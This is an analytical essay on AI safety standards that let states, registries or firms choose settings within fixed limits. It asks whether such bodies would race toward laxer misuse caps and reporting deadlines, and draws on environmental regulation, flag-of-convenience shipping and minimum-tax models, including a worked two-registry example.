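# Local discretion within fixed limits in shared AI safety standards

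## Shared standards with adjustable settings

A shared safety standard with adjustable settings fixes most requirements for everyone and lets states, registries, auditors or firms choose the remaining values within limits. An AI standard of this kind might require every developer of a powerful model to report serious incidents, for example, but let each state decide how many days the developer has to do it. Building codes and bank regulation have long worked this way, and parts of AI law now resemble them. If the bodies that choose the settings want to attract developers, each has some reason to choose a laxer value than its neighbours, and the neighbours have reason to follow. Limits on the choice might prevent this. Or the published values might stay within the limits while laboratories run tests more leniently or inspectors become more forgiving of failures, which is harder to see.

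OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing where to operate by where the rules are lightest, will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI, cites this warning with scepticism, which may be justified. But an official who believes that firms will leave has a motive to loosen the rules, whether or not any firm would go.

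### Terms and a running example

The *central standard* is the set of rules that binds everyone in the scheme. A *setting* is a value the central standard leaves open, such as a test threshold or a reporting deadline. The *local setter* is whoever chooses that value, which may be a state, a registry, a supervisor or a firm. A company that writes its own risk thresholds is a local setter, so "local" need not mean geographical. A *registry* is a body that enters developers or models on an official list and applies the standard to them.

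*Strictness* is how demanding a setting is. The *floor* is the least strict setting the central standard permits, and the *ceiling* is the strictest. The *default* is the setting that applies unless the local setter chooses another.

Suppose a central standard includes a misuse test, a fixed list of 1,000 prompts that ask a model for dangerous help, graded the same way everywhere. To enter a registry's list, a model must not give that help more often than the registry's cap allows. The standard lets each registry set its cap anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and the cap is 1% if the registry doesn't choose one. A model that gives dangerous help on 14 prompts has a failure rate of 1.4%, so a registry with a 2% cap would admit it, but registries with a 0.5% cap or the default would reject it.

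"Floor" and "ceiling" always refer to strictness, not to the size of the number. In this example, the floor is 2%, the highest cap a registry may choose, and the ceiling is 0.5%, the lowest. A registry that raises its cap from 1% to 2% has lowered its strictness as far as the standard allows. A smaller number is also stricter for deadlines. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that New York's law on advanced AI gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident while California's gives them 15 days, so New York's deadline is stricter. For other settings, such as the number of prompts in a test or the size of a fine, a larger number is stricter and the floor is the smallest number allowed.

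### Four ways to limit a setting

A central standard can set only a minimum level of protection and let local bodies choose anything stricter. In the misuse example, a registry could then choose any cap from 2% down to zero. The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this form for workplaces. Member states may not protect workers less than the Act does, but under Article 2(11), in the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory hosts, they may keep or introduce laws that are "more favourable to workers" where employers use AI.

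A ceiling without a floor is stranger in a safety rule. It would let a registry choose 0.5% or anything laxer, including no cap at all. This makes sense where the centre mainly fears that somebody will demand too much. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill on advanced AI that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, has such a ceiling in its definition of the models it covers. The bill applies to models whose developers trained them with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lets an official in the Department of Commerce raise that threshold by regulation but gives no power to lower it. A higher threshold covers fewer models, so 10²⁶ is the strictest setting the official can choose. The bill sets no numerical limit on how high the threshold can go, but the official must aim for one that covers the models and developers that present catastrophic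 risk. This official is federal rather than local, but a standard could give a registry the same kind of power.

The misuse example is a range, with both a floor and a ceiling. The AI Act contains a real one for police use of live biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The Act lists the purposes that can justify this use. According to *Recital 37* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, member states "remain free" to authorise it for only some of those purposes, or for none. The least strict option, the floor, is to authorise the whole list, and the strictest, the ceiling, is to authorise nothing. Registries can all be ranked by failure rate, but many real settings, including this one, have no single order of strictness between the two ends. If one country authorises only searches for victims and another only the prevention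 of terrorist attacks, neither is plainly stricter.

The last form is a default that local bodies may depart from if they have good reason. A registry would have to apply the 1% cap unless it could give an acceptable reason for using another. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models works roughly like this, with each firm in the registry's position. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show by what METR calls "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the law. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for designing buildings and bridges, are more specific about which reasons are acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Nationally Determined Parameters*, countries should depart from a recommended value only where geography, geology, climate or a specific level of protection makes it necessary.

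How tightly such a default binds depends on who judges the reasons. If the local setter judges its own reasons, the default is close to advice. Unless the standard also sets a range, a good enough reason could in principle support any value. The misuse example, by contrast, has a range and a default but doesn't require a registry to explain a move from 1% to 2%.

### Why leave settings open

The most familiar reason for adjustable settings is that conditions differ from place to place. A roof in the Alps has to carry more snow than a roof in Sicily, so the Eurocodes let each country supply its own snow map. This reason applies only partly to AI. A model that provides instructions for making a pathogen endangers people on both sides of a border, regardless of local conditions at the registry that admitted it. The reason applies better to settings that depend on local institutions. For example,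 a 72-hour deadline for incident reports is much more useful to an agency with the staff to read them promptly than to one without.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept in return for a benefit. The FRONTIER Act requires this kind of judgment because its central test depends on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Given the same evidence, two careful bodies could weigh medical progress against the chance of a disaster differently and set caps of 0.5% and 1.5% without either making an error. But the disaster may harm people who never accepted the trade. Risk tolerance is therefore a strong argument for local discretion when harm stays within the jurisdiction, but a weak one for the harms from advanced AI that worry legislators most, because those can cross borders.

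Another argument for local discretion is that it lets regulators compare different settings. Nobody knows the best reporting deadline for AI incidents. Once New York's law takes effect at the start of 2027, officials will be able to compare what developers report after three days with what they report after fifteen. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly treats state and foreign laws as a source of lessons for a national one. Incident reports arrive often enough for such comparisons, but catastrophes are hopefully too rare, so years of variation in a misuse cap might teach regulators very little about which cap was safe.

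Discretion can also help governments agree on a standard. Those that would reject a single number may accept a range that contains the number they want. The European Commission describes the Eurocodes as having "safeguarded" the right of national authorities to determine values on safety matters, which suggests that those authorities did not intend to give it up. A central standard that allows some local variation may bind more jurisdictions than a uniform one that half of them refuse to join.

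The reason most specific to AI is how fast it changes. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes AI as a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Bailey concludes that the law should begin by requiring developers to be open about their safety practices, but the pace of change also supports adjustable settings. A misuse test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may not do so next year, and a registry can change a threshold faster than a legislature can. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar case for relying on specialist auditors while the government sets the criteria for licensing them.

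### Why limit them

Each of these reasons supports some discretion, but not unlimited discretion. The AI Act's preamble explains the preference for common rules. *Recital 3*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that AI systems circulate easily across borders and that diverging national rules could split the market and leave companies unsure of the law. The European Commission's *Recital 176* adds that, because of the "scale or effects" of the task, the Union can do it better than its members can. The risk of a split market supports a ceiling on strictness at least as much as a floor, since a country that is much stricter than the rest divides the market just as a laxer one does. The case for a floor rests on harm that crosses borders. A registry that admits a risky model collects the fee and perhaps the jobs, while everyone the model can reach is exposed to the danger.

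Other industries suggest that a minimum safety standard can hold under heavy commercial pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives three reasons why drug companies, which also compete to reach the market first, rarely race to the bottom on safety: regulators demand extensive tests before sale, courts and insurers make failures expensive, and patients and doctors prefer proven medicines. Together these pressures raise the minimum standard that the whole field accepts. AI had little of this when the paper appeared in August 2025. American states have since passed laws on advanced AI, but those laws mainly require disclosure, and publishing a safety plan is much less demanding than winning approval for a drug. The drug comparison also slightly overstates how well limits work on their own, because liability and cautious buyers helped maintain the drug industry's standard.

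There is some experimental evidence for this pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The players stood in for developers, not regulators, so the result cannot show that registries would undercut one another. It does suggest that developers who are losing the race would be the ones to look for a lax registry.

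### The nearest arrangements in AI today

No AI regime yet has several registries competing under one central standard. Four existing or proposed arrangements have some of the parts.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois on advanced AI look most like a common standard with different settings. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that they share scope, definitions and core obligations and appear coordinated, with Illinois adding an audit requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists further differences between the California and New York laws, including California's protections for employees who report wrongdoing and New York's requirement that developers register with the state. But no higher authority has set a floor or a ceiling for the three laws, and a developer cannot choose to follow only one of them. New York's law applies to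 any covered model that a company develops or operates even partly in the state. A company with customers in both California and New York has to satisfy both laws, so each state has much less to gain from lax rules.

The European Union sets common rules and leaves little room for national choice. In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office says countries may be stricter than the AI Act but not more relaxed. That is right for biometric identification but too broad as a general rule, because under the Act's first recital member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. Orssich also concedes "a tiny bit of margin in practice", which comes from national enforcement. EU legislators evidently think that margin matters, since they warn against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" in a 2026 amendment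 to the Act, available in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex.

AI companies set their own risk thresholds and the accompanying safeguards in their safety frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal regulations would set minimum requirements for what a framework must address, but each large developer would still identify the thresholds it uses.

The same bill most resembles the invented registries in how it treats outside verifiers, the auditors and evaluators that judge whether a firm meets a standard. The official list of developers would be a single federal one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and states could not add new obligations on the subjects the bill covers. There would, however, be several verifiers. Trahan, a co-sponsor, announced an updated version in November 2026, as Targeted News Service reported, with the full text still to come. In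 the July text, an organisation that wants a licence proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Commerce official must find every element of the plan adequate before granting one. The official must also withdraw the licence if the methods become obsolete. The largest developers would each have to retain a verifier, and Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, welcomes the prospect of a "competitive marketplace" of them. Because the bill sets no numerical threshold for "adequate", its minimum requirement, two verifiers with quite different tests could both hold licences, and a developer could compare them before deciding which to hire.

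## What counts as a race to the laxest setting

Local setters are in a race to the laxest setting when they loosen their settings in response to one another until all of them are laxer than they would jointly choose. Suppose two registries start with the default cap of 1%. One raises its cap to 1.5%, and developers with borderline models begin to register there. The other then raises its cap to win them back. Each registry ends up with about as many developers as before, but both now admit riskier models. This counts as a race if the two registries would have agreed to stay at 1% had they been able to hold each other to it.

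The standard model of such a race is the prisoner's dilemma, with a registry that loosens its setting in the position of a prisoner who confesses. In the version given in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997), two prisoners each serve three years if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves six. Each serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of three.

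Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, started a long argument in 1992 by denying that American states behave like this. *Facts Are Stubborn Things* (Saleska and Engel, 1998) quotes his definition of a race, which compares a state that has rivals with an otherwise identical "island" state that has none. A "race to the bottom", as this literature usually calls it, occurs if the state with rivals chooses a laxer standard than the island would and the resulting laxer standards are bad for society. Swire, another legal scholar, separated these two conditions in the title of a 1996 article, calling them a "race to laxity" and a "race to undesirability".

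Standards can also be too lax without a race. A registry that bears a tenth of the harm from the models it admits might choose a 2% cap even if no other registry existed, while everyone exposed to the models, deciding together, would choose 0.5%. Revesz insists on distinguishing this from a race because the remedies differ. A widespread race would justify central rules for every firm that can move, but harm that crosses borders calls for a narrower rule aimed at that harm.

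### Changes that resemble a race

A registry whose public tolerates more risk might choose a 2% cap even if it had no rivals. Several registries with similar publics could all choose the laxest setting allowed for this reason, so a cluster of lax settings is weak evidence of a race.

Registries also copy each other for good reasons. One registry might find that a 1% cap keeps out safe models because the graders mistake ordinary chemistry answers for dangerous help. If it raises the cap to 1.5% and a second registry reads the evidence and does the same, the second has loosened its cap because the first did. But both are better off, and they would have agreed to the change if they had decided together.

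Some jurisdictions respond to others by tightening their standards. The political scientist David Vogel argued that California has led other American states on car emissions since the early 1970s, a pattern known as the "California effect". A carmaker has to meet California's standard to sell cars there. Once it has designed a cleaner car, it may find it cheaper to sell that car everywhere, and it then has little reason to oppose the same rule in other states. California introduced its vehicle standards in 1967, and they became the basis for later federal standards (Oates, 2001, *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*).

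The California effect seems to be narrower than its name suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked for it in each state's industry spending on controlling pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994. They found that California played at best a minor role, and even its neighbours did not appear to use it as a guide. Revesz's distinction between rules about products and rules about how factories operate may explain this. A rule about a product, such as a limit on a car's exhaust, follows the product wherever a company sells it, while a rule about how a factory operates applies only within the state. A factory in Nevada can therefore ignore California's factory rule and still sell its goods in Los Angeles.

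AI rules can apply either to a product or to how it is made. A misuse test that a model must pass before Californians can use it works like a rule about car exhaust, and a developer might well apply the same safeguards everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. A rule about security at the site where a company trains its models is closer to a factory rule, and a large market has much less power to spread it.

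### What a race needs, and whether AI has it

Registries can race to the laxest setting only if developers can move between them and keep their customers after moving. Strict settings must also burden developers enough to make moving worthwhile, and registries must gain from hosting developers. A registry has even more reason to loosen its settings if some of the harm falls outside its territory.

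How easily a developer can move depends on what it has to take along. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, lists what holds a factory in place: the fixed cost of the plant, nearby resources and transport, and the supply of workers. AI developers have similar ties, since data centres need land and a lot of electricity, and researchers may not want to move. But a trained model is a file, so if a registry admits models without requiring the developer to bring its staff or computers, switching registries is mostly paperwork. Under the FRONTIER Act, switching verifiers might require little more than a contract with another auditor.

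Strictness costs companies much more in some settings than in others. A shorter deadline for incident reports takes some staff time, but a misuse cap can stop a company from selling a model it has already paid to train, or delay the sale while competitors take the customers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites companies that say well-designed governance frameworks streamline their development. That is plausible for clear rules a company can plan around, but it is hard to see how such frameworks help a company whose finished model fails the test. I expect a race to loosen deadlines to be much weaker than a race to loosen caps.

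American states offer large incentives to attract firms. Fredriksson, List and Millimet (2003), in *Chasing the Smokestack*, report that Alabama beat 34 other states to a Mercedes factory in 1993 with incentives worth $300 million. Tennessee offered Nissan about $11,000 per job and later offered Saturn $26,000. A registry that only lists a model receives just a fee, so it has less to gain than a state that attracts a factory, unless the registry is small and fees make up much of its income. Konisky tested a similar idea and found modest evidence that states with smaller economies respond more to their competitors. A commercial verifier gains more directly, because its clients may provide all of its revenue.

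Oates's account of pollution helps in deciding how much of the harm falls elsewhere. In the simplest case, environmental quality in place *i* depends only on that place's own emissions, or Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). This is roughly true of local drinking water. At the other extreme, quality depends on total emissions from all places, E, so Qᵢ = f(E). Carbon dioxide is an example, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Most pollution lies between the two, and who suffers depends on who emits what and where.

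AI harms, like pollution, can stay local or cross borders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes both failures that disrupt one city's traffic management and engineered pandemics. The misuse cap guards against harm that crosses borders, much like the harm from carbon dioxide. Saleska and Engel point out that states could race even if all the pollution stayed at home. But a registry that bears little of the harm gives up little by loosening, so a small fee may be enough to tempt it.

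A race to the laxest setting requires that developers based in a lax jurisdiction can serve customers in stricter ones without following the stricter rules. Today's AI laws mostly don't allow this. A developer that moves its headquarters is still subject to New York's law as long as it keeps its New York users, and the EU's AI Act covers developers outside the Union that put their models on its market. Developers therefore gain much less from being based somewhere lax. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because users in a strict jurisdiction can obtain them whatever the law there requires of the developer.

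A common standard with several registries could easily restore the missing condition. Its designers might well want admission by any one registry to open the whole market, so that the market doesn't split. If it did, a developer could register under the 2% cap and sell to people whose own registry had chosen 0.5%, which would make the laxest registry more attractive.

### Whether competition does harm

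Revesz argues that even real competition between states may be good for their residents. A state that tries to attract industry is selling the right to locate there. Competition among sellers usually benefits society, and Revesz asks why it should be different when states are the sellers.

The main support for this view is a model that the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, many small jurisdictions compete for mobile capital, and each chooses a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More capital raises local wages, but attracting it means accepting lower taxes or dirtier air. Suppose a slightly stricter limit on smoke would cost each resident $100 in wages. The jurisdiction gains by tightening the limit if residents value the cleaner air at $120, and by loosening it if they value the cleaner air at only $80. It stops adjusting the limit when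 the two amounts are equal, and because the smoke doesn't reach other jurisdictions, this is also best for society. The tax on capital settles at the level that just covers the public services firms use.

Oates later explained how much this result depends on its assumptions. The jurisdictions must be too small to affect the national return on capital, must ignore how their neighbours will react, and must be able to tax residents and firms separately for the services each receives. A government that can tax only capital loses revenue whenever a firm leaves, which gives it a reason to set standards too lax. Levinson (2003), in *Environmental Regulatory Competition*, accepts that competition can be efficient in theory but considers the necessary conditions unlikely in practice.

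Revesz agrees that the model can fail but argues that the resulting standards can be too strict as well as too lax. If states subsidise firms on balance, as Alabama did with Mercedes, the model predicts standards that are too strict. Bargaining can also produce a standard that is too lax if the firm has market power, or too strict if the state does. Some failures would therefore justify a central maximum, and Revesz sees no general case for central minimums.

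For AI, this argument gives reasons to expect both laxity and strictness. There are few leading developers, so losing one would matter to a registry, which pushes it towards laxity. But the European Union and California have room to be strict because developers badly want access to their markets. Oates and Schwab's result depends on harm staying local, so it does not apply to the misuse cap, which even perfectly competitive registries would set too lax.

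In a 1996 reply to Revesz, law professor Daniel Esty answered the comparison with ordinary sellers by arguing that "states act strategically". For *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (1997), Kirsten Engel looked for evidence by surveying state regulators and others who influence environmental standards. Nearly a third of the environmental regulators said their state had altered a standard when another state had a less stringent one, and slightly fewer said it had done so when another state's standard was more stringent.

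Engel compared these answers with studies of where firms build. In one, the economist Timothy Bartik estimated that a state would lose at most 3.3% of the new plants it would otherwise have attracted if it tightened its limits on soot and dust enough to move from the national average into the strictest third. A comparable rise in union membership would reduce the number of new plants by 30% to 40%. Engel concluded that states were giving up environmental quality and getting almost nothing in return.

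Revesz replied that the original standards might have been too strict, in which case relaxing them was an improvement. Saleska and Engel tested this with a survey that asked state regulators twelve questions about relaxing, not adopting or not enforcing standards for fear of losing industry. They scored each state by the number of "yes" answers. If Revesz was right, states with high scores should have had dirtier environments but stronger economies. High scores among water regulators were associated with worse water quality (a correlation of −0.5), but there was no sign of faster growth in jobs, income or output. This weakens Revesz's reply but doesn't refute it, since officials in states with weak economies may feel the most pressure to relax standards.

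Saleska and Engel acknowledge that the result also fits the prisoner's dilemma poorly. Prisoners confess because they benefit from it, whereas these states seem to have loosened their rules for almost no benefit. Saleska and Engel suggest that the officials' own incentives differed from their state's interests. An official who keeps a strict rule and then loses a factory may take the blame even if the rule had nothing to do with it. Konisky, however, cites several studies from 2000 onwards in which investment did respond to differences in environmental rules. If those studies are right, loosening brings more benefit than Engel thought and firms are more mobile, which makes a true prisoner's dilemma more plausible.

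For adjustable standards, the most important part of the dispute is what happens after the centre intervenes. Revesz argued that states that could no longer compete on environmental rules would compete on other rules or on taxes, so the damage would just move. Esty thought this would be an improvement, because environmental policy is obscure and some of its harms are irreversible, while the costs and benefits of other policies are easier to compare.

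Revesz answered that obscurity can sometimes help. If both prisoners wrongly believe that staying silent while the other confesses brings four years instead of six, neither gains by confessing when the other does, since that brings five. They may therefore avoid the worst joint result. This shows that Esty's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but it is a weak reason to expect officials' mistakes to help. Esty's argument has a more serious limit for AI. It works if a fixed misuse cap leads registries to compete through tax breaks, which anyone can count, but not if they compete by testing more leniently, which is harder to observe than the cap.

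### How American states responded to each other

In a separate 2002 article that Konisky summarises, Fredriksson and Millimet studied whether states react to each other's environmental policies, measuring strictness by what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution. States reacted within about two years to changes in adjoining states and within about five to changes in more distant ones. But they followed neighbours that had started out stricter and not those that had started out laxer, which is more like a race to the top.

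The 2003 study by Fredriksson and colleagues shows why looking at one policy at a time can mislead. It covers 48 states from 1977 to 1994 and measures strictness by dividing what a state's industries spent on pollution control per dollar of output by what its mix of industries would predict. This way, a state full of paper mills doesn't look strict just because paper mills spend a lot everywhere. A shared recession may also lead neighbouring states to change their policies together, so the economists used characteristics such as population to isolate the part of the neighbours' policies that a shared shock would not explain.

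They found that a 10% rise in neighbours' public spending was associated with a 12.3% fall in a state's own relative spending on pollution control. States may have responded to their neighbours' new roads and services by relaxing environmental rules. The size of the estimate calls for some caution because it is a same-year effect and the spending measure includes far more than infrastructure. Still, a researcher who compared only states' environmental rules would have missed this association.

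All of this happened after federal minimum standards were in place, so it can't show what states would have done without them. The earlier record is mixed. Oates reports that national emissions of particulate matter had been falling since the late 1940s and that 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956, before the federal standards of 1970. But emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing until 1970.

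The clearest downward pattern comes from mine safety. In a 2006 study that Konisky describes, Neal Woods found that states under the same written federal rules eased their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' but did not tighten it when it was laxer.

### Ships and their flags

Merchant shipping has had competing registries for about a century. Every ship flies the flag of the state that registers it, and that state is mainly responsible for its safety. Open registries, such as those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, accept ships whose owners live elsewhere. An owner can change flags by filing paperwork, often to save on taxes, crews or repairs, and the registry collects fees. When a ship is wrecked, any oil it spills usually reaches another country's coast. The *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, flew the Liberian flag. For a long time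 a ship could call at most of the world's ports whatever flag it flew, so shipping met every condition for a race to the laxest setting.

International conventions on safety and pollution set minimum standards but left much of the checking to the flag state, which could accept a convention and do little to enforce it. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. They apply the conventions to every foreign ship, even if its flag state never ratified them, and inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record.

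Port inspection leaves owners free to choose a lax registry but makes that choice expensive, because a detained ship earns nothing. In the 2006 book *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that open registries under this kind of pressure raised their standards to a middle level, below that of the strictest traditional maritime states. That fits the design of the inspections, which enforce the common conventions and give a registry little reason to go beyond them.

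The AI equivalent would be for each jurisdiction to test models when they reach its users, regardless of which registry admitted them. A registry with a lenient laboratory would then have less to offer developers. But an inspector can walk around a ship in port, while a model may run on computers in another country, and its developer can change it after the test. Without continuing access to the model and some power to block its sale, a jurisdiction's testing would be much weaker than port inspection.

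### Whether AI companies would leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI still sells its products in the EU.

Konisky distinguishes credible threats to relocate from "cheap talk". Leaving Europe would have meant giving up European customers, which is far more expensive than moving a registration. A threat to move between registries would be much easier to believe if they all gave access to the same market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that regulation attracts investment, since rich markets tend to have more of both.

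*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against cutting safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Countries that do this are also racing by the definition used here if each would prefer that all of them kept the rules, even though they aren't competing to host companies. The article argues that there is little to gain, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The argument resembles Engel's finding about factories.

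## What a fixed minimum does to competing registries

If registries do compete by loosening their standards, the obvious remedy is a fixed minimum. It stops the laxest registry from loosening its standards further, and it may also lead stricter registries to raise theirs, because they no longer have such a lax rival to match. A small model with invented numbers shows how this works and where it fails.

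### Two registries with numbers

In this example, each registry has a strictness score, with higher scores meaning stricter settings. Without a rival, registry 1 would choose 8 and registry 2 would choose 4. Each also wants to attract developers, and for that purpose would like to be 2 points laxer than the other. Both give the two aims equal weight. We also assume that developers face exactly the settings the registries publish, so neither registry can secretly loosen its testing.

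Registry 1 then has to compromise between 8 and a score 2 points below registry 2's. With equal weights it goes halfway:

s₁ = ½ × 8 + ½ × (s₂ − 2) = 3 + 0.5s₂

Registry 2 does the same with its own preferred score of 4:

s₂ = ½ × 4 + ½ × (s₁ − 2) = 1 + 0.5s₁

Economists call these equations best responses because each gives the setting one registry would choose once it knows the other's. The 0.5 means that when one registry loosens its setting by a point, the other loosens its own by half a point.

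Suppose they start at 8 and 4. Registry 1 responds to its rival's 4 by dropping to 5. Registry 2 then drops to 3.5, registry 1 to 4.75, and the steps keep shrinking. Substituting registry 2's equation into registry 1's gives the point where they stop, s₁ = 3 + 0.5(1 + 0.5s₁) = 3.5 + 0.25s₁, so s₁ = 3.5 ÷ 0.75 = 4.67, and s₂ = 1 + 0.5 × 4.67 = 3.33. Registry 1 has given up more than three points of strictness and registry 2 less than one.

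This is a race in the sense used earlier, because both scores are laxer than the registries would jointly choose. Suppose a registry's dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared distances between its score and each of its two aims, which is smallest when the score is halfway between them. If the registries chose together to minimise their total dissatisfaction, they would pick 6.4 and 5.6, well above 4.67 and 3.33.

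With a floor of 5, registry 2 would still prefer 1 + 0.5s₁, but that is below 5 unless registry 1 is at 8 or higher, so it settles at 5. Registry 1 responds with 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. The floor raises registry 2 by 1.67 points and registry 1 by half as much, and registry 1 ends up stricter than the floor requires.

| Floor | Registry 1's setting | Registry 2's setting | Registry 1's dissatisfaction | Registry 2's dissatisfaction |
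|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 3.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 0.89 |
| 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

A floor below 3.33 has no effect because both registries already exceed it. Registry 2 gains only from a floor between 3.33 and about 3.87, and it prefers 3.6. A floor of 5 leaves it worse off than competing without a floor, so a standard that needs registry 2's consent may end up with a floor too low to change much.

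Registry 1 gains about four times as much from a floor of 5 as registry 2 loses, if a point of dissatisfaction means the same to both. Registry 1 could therefore compensate registry 2 for accepting the floor and still be better off.

### The same problem in sales taxes

In the best-known analysis of such a floor, *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Kanbur and Keen (1993) modelled two countries of different sizes that compete for shoppers through their tax rates. They found that both countries benefit from a minimum tax set anywhere between the two rates they would otherwise choose.

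The set-up is simple, and Verdonck (2004), in *A Note on Kanbur and Keen*, restates it. Two countries lie side by side on a line, with people spread evenly within each. Everyone buys one unit of the same good, which costs the same to produce in both countries. People can buy it at home or travel to the border and buy it at the neighbour's tax rate. Each government wants as much tax revenue as possible, and the two choose their rates at the same time. If δ is the cost of travelling from the far end of a country to the border and back, and θ is the small country's population divided by the large one's, the taxes settle at:

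small country: t = δ(1/3 + 2θ/3)

large country: T = δ(2/3 + θ/3)

Suppose the large country has 4 million people, the small one has 1 million, and δ is $12. The small country charges $6 and the large one $9. The $3 saving covers the trip for the quarter of the large country's people who live closest to the border, so 1 million of them shop in the small country. The small country collects $6 from each of 2 million shoppers, or $12 million, and the large country collects $9 from each of 3 million, or $27 million. The small country undercuts the large one because it has few shoppers of its own to lose revenue on and many foreign ones to attract.

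With a minimum tax of $7, the small country charges $7. The large country is less exposed to undercutting, so it raises its own tax to $9.50. Fewer shoppers cross the border, but the small country now collects about $12.8 million and the large one $30.1 million. The small country gains only because the large one raises its tax. If the large country had stayed at $9, the small one would have collected slightly less than before. A common rate of $8 would be much worse for the small country, which would lose all its foreign shoppers and collect only $8 million.

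Both taxes are proportional to the cost of travel. If that cost, δ, fell from $12 to $1.20, the countries would charge 60 and 90 cents. Switching registries may take a developer little more than paperwork, which suggests that competition between AI registries could be fierce without a fixed minimum.

The governments in Kanbur and Keen's model care only about revenue, whereas registry 2 has its own view of how strict to be, and a high floor takes it further from that view. In *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation*, Hebous and Keen (2022) similarly let governments care about their taxpayers' income as well as revenue. The low-tax country then no longer gains from every minimum between the two original rates. It has a preferred minimum and a higher one beyond which it would rather have no agreement, as registry 2 does at 3.6 and 3.87. In their calibration, a considerable range of minimums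 still benefits both countries.

The result depends on the stricter side responding. Hebous and Keen cite two estimates for corporate taxes. Devereux and colleagues found that when the average foreign rate falls by one point, an advanced country cuts its own by 0.34 to 0.67 points. Crivelli and colleagues found a cut of 0.25 to 0.3 points in a sample that included developing countries. The invented response of 0.5 is plausible for taxes. There are no competing AI registries to study, so nobody knows the right number for registries.

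Differences in production costs can also change the result. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, finds that a minimum tax can reduce a country's revenue when the good costs more to make in one country than in the other. A registry could be in a similar position if it takes six months to process an application that its rival handles in two weeks. It may need a laxer setting to attract any applicants, and a floor would remove its only advantage.

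Verdonck proposes payments to countries that would lose from cooperation. When the cost of travel is close to the most that shoppers would pay for the good, a small country with less than a quarter of its neighbour's population collects more revenue by undercutting than by cooperating fully. A transfer from the larger country can make cooperation worthwhile for both, and so can pooling the revenue and dividing it by an agreed formula. AI registries could pool their fees in the same way. A registry that kept only a fixed share of the pool would gain much less from taking a developer from another registry.

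### If the stricter registry moves first

In both models, the two sides choose at the same time. Suppose instead that registry 1 announces its setting first, knowing that registry 2 will respond with 1 + 0.5s₁. Registry 1 now has a reason to stay strict, because each point it takes off its own setting lowers registry 2's by half a point. Its best choice is 6, and registry 2 responds with 4.

A floor weakens that reason. With a floor of 4, which registry 2 already meets, registry 1 can loosen to 5 without registry 2 following. With a floor of 5, the registries end up at 5.5 and 5, as in the simultaneous version, but registry 1 has become laxer rather than stricter. Hebous and Keen acknowledge this exception for taxes, where a minimum just above the low-tax country's rate makes that country worse off if either country moves first.

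Germany provides a test because its municipalities set their own tax rates on business profits. Some charged nothing until 2004, when federal law imposed a minimum of about 9.1%. *Tax Competition Effects of a Minimum Tax Rate* (Buettner and Poehnlein, 2023) compared municipalities within 15 kilometres of one of 30 tax havens with municipalities further away, using data from 1999 to 2008. Most of the neighbours did not change their rates, but the high-tax neighbours cut theirs by about half a percentage point without losing revenue. This fits the model in which the high-tax side leads.

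*Norderfriedrichskoog! Tax Havens, Tax Competition and the Introduction of a Minimum Tax*, named after a tiny North Sea town that charged no business tax, examines the same reform using firms' tax returns. It reports no rise or fall in tax rates, either among municipalities in general or among the havens' neighbours. The two studies may be compatible, since a small cut by high-tax towns may not show up in an average. But neither study found the upward pull on rates that makes floors so attractive in the registry model.

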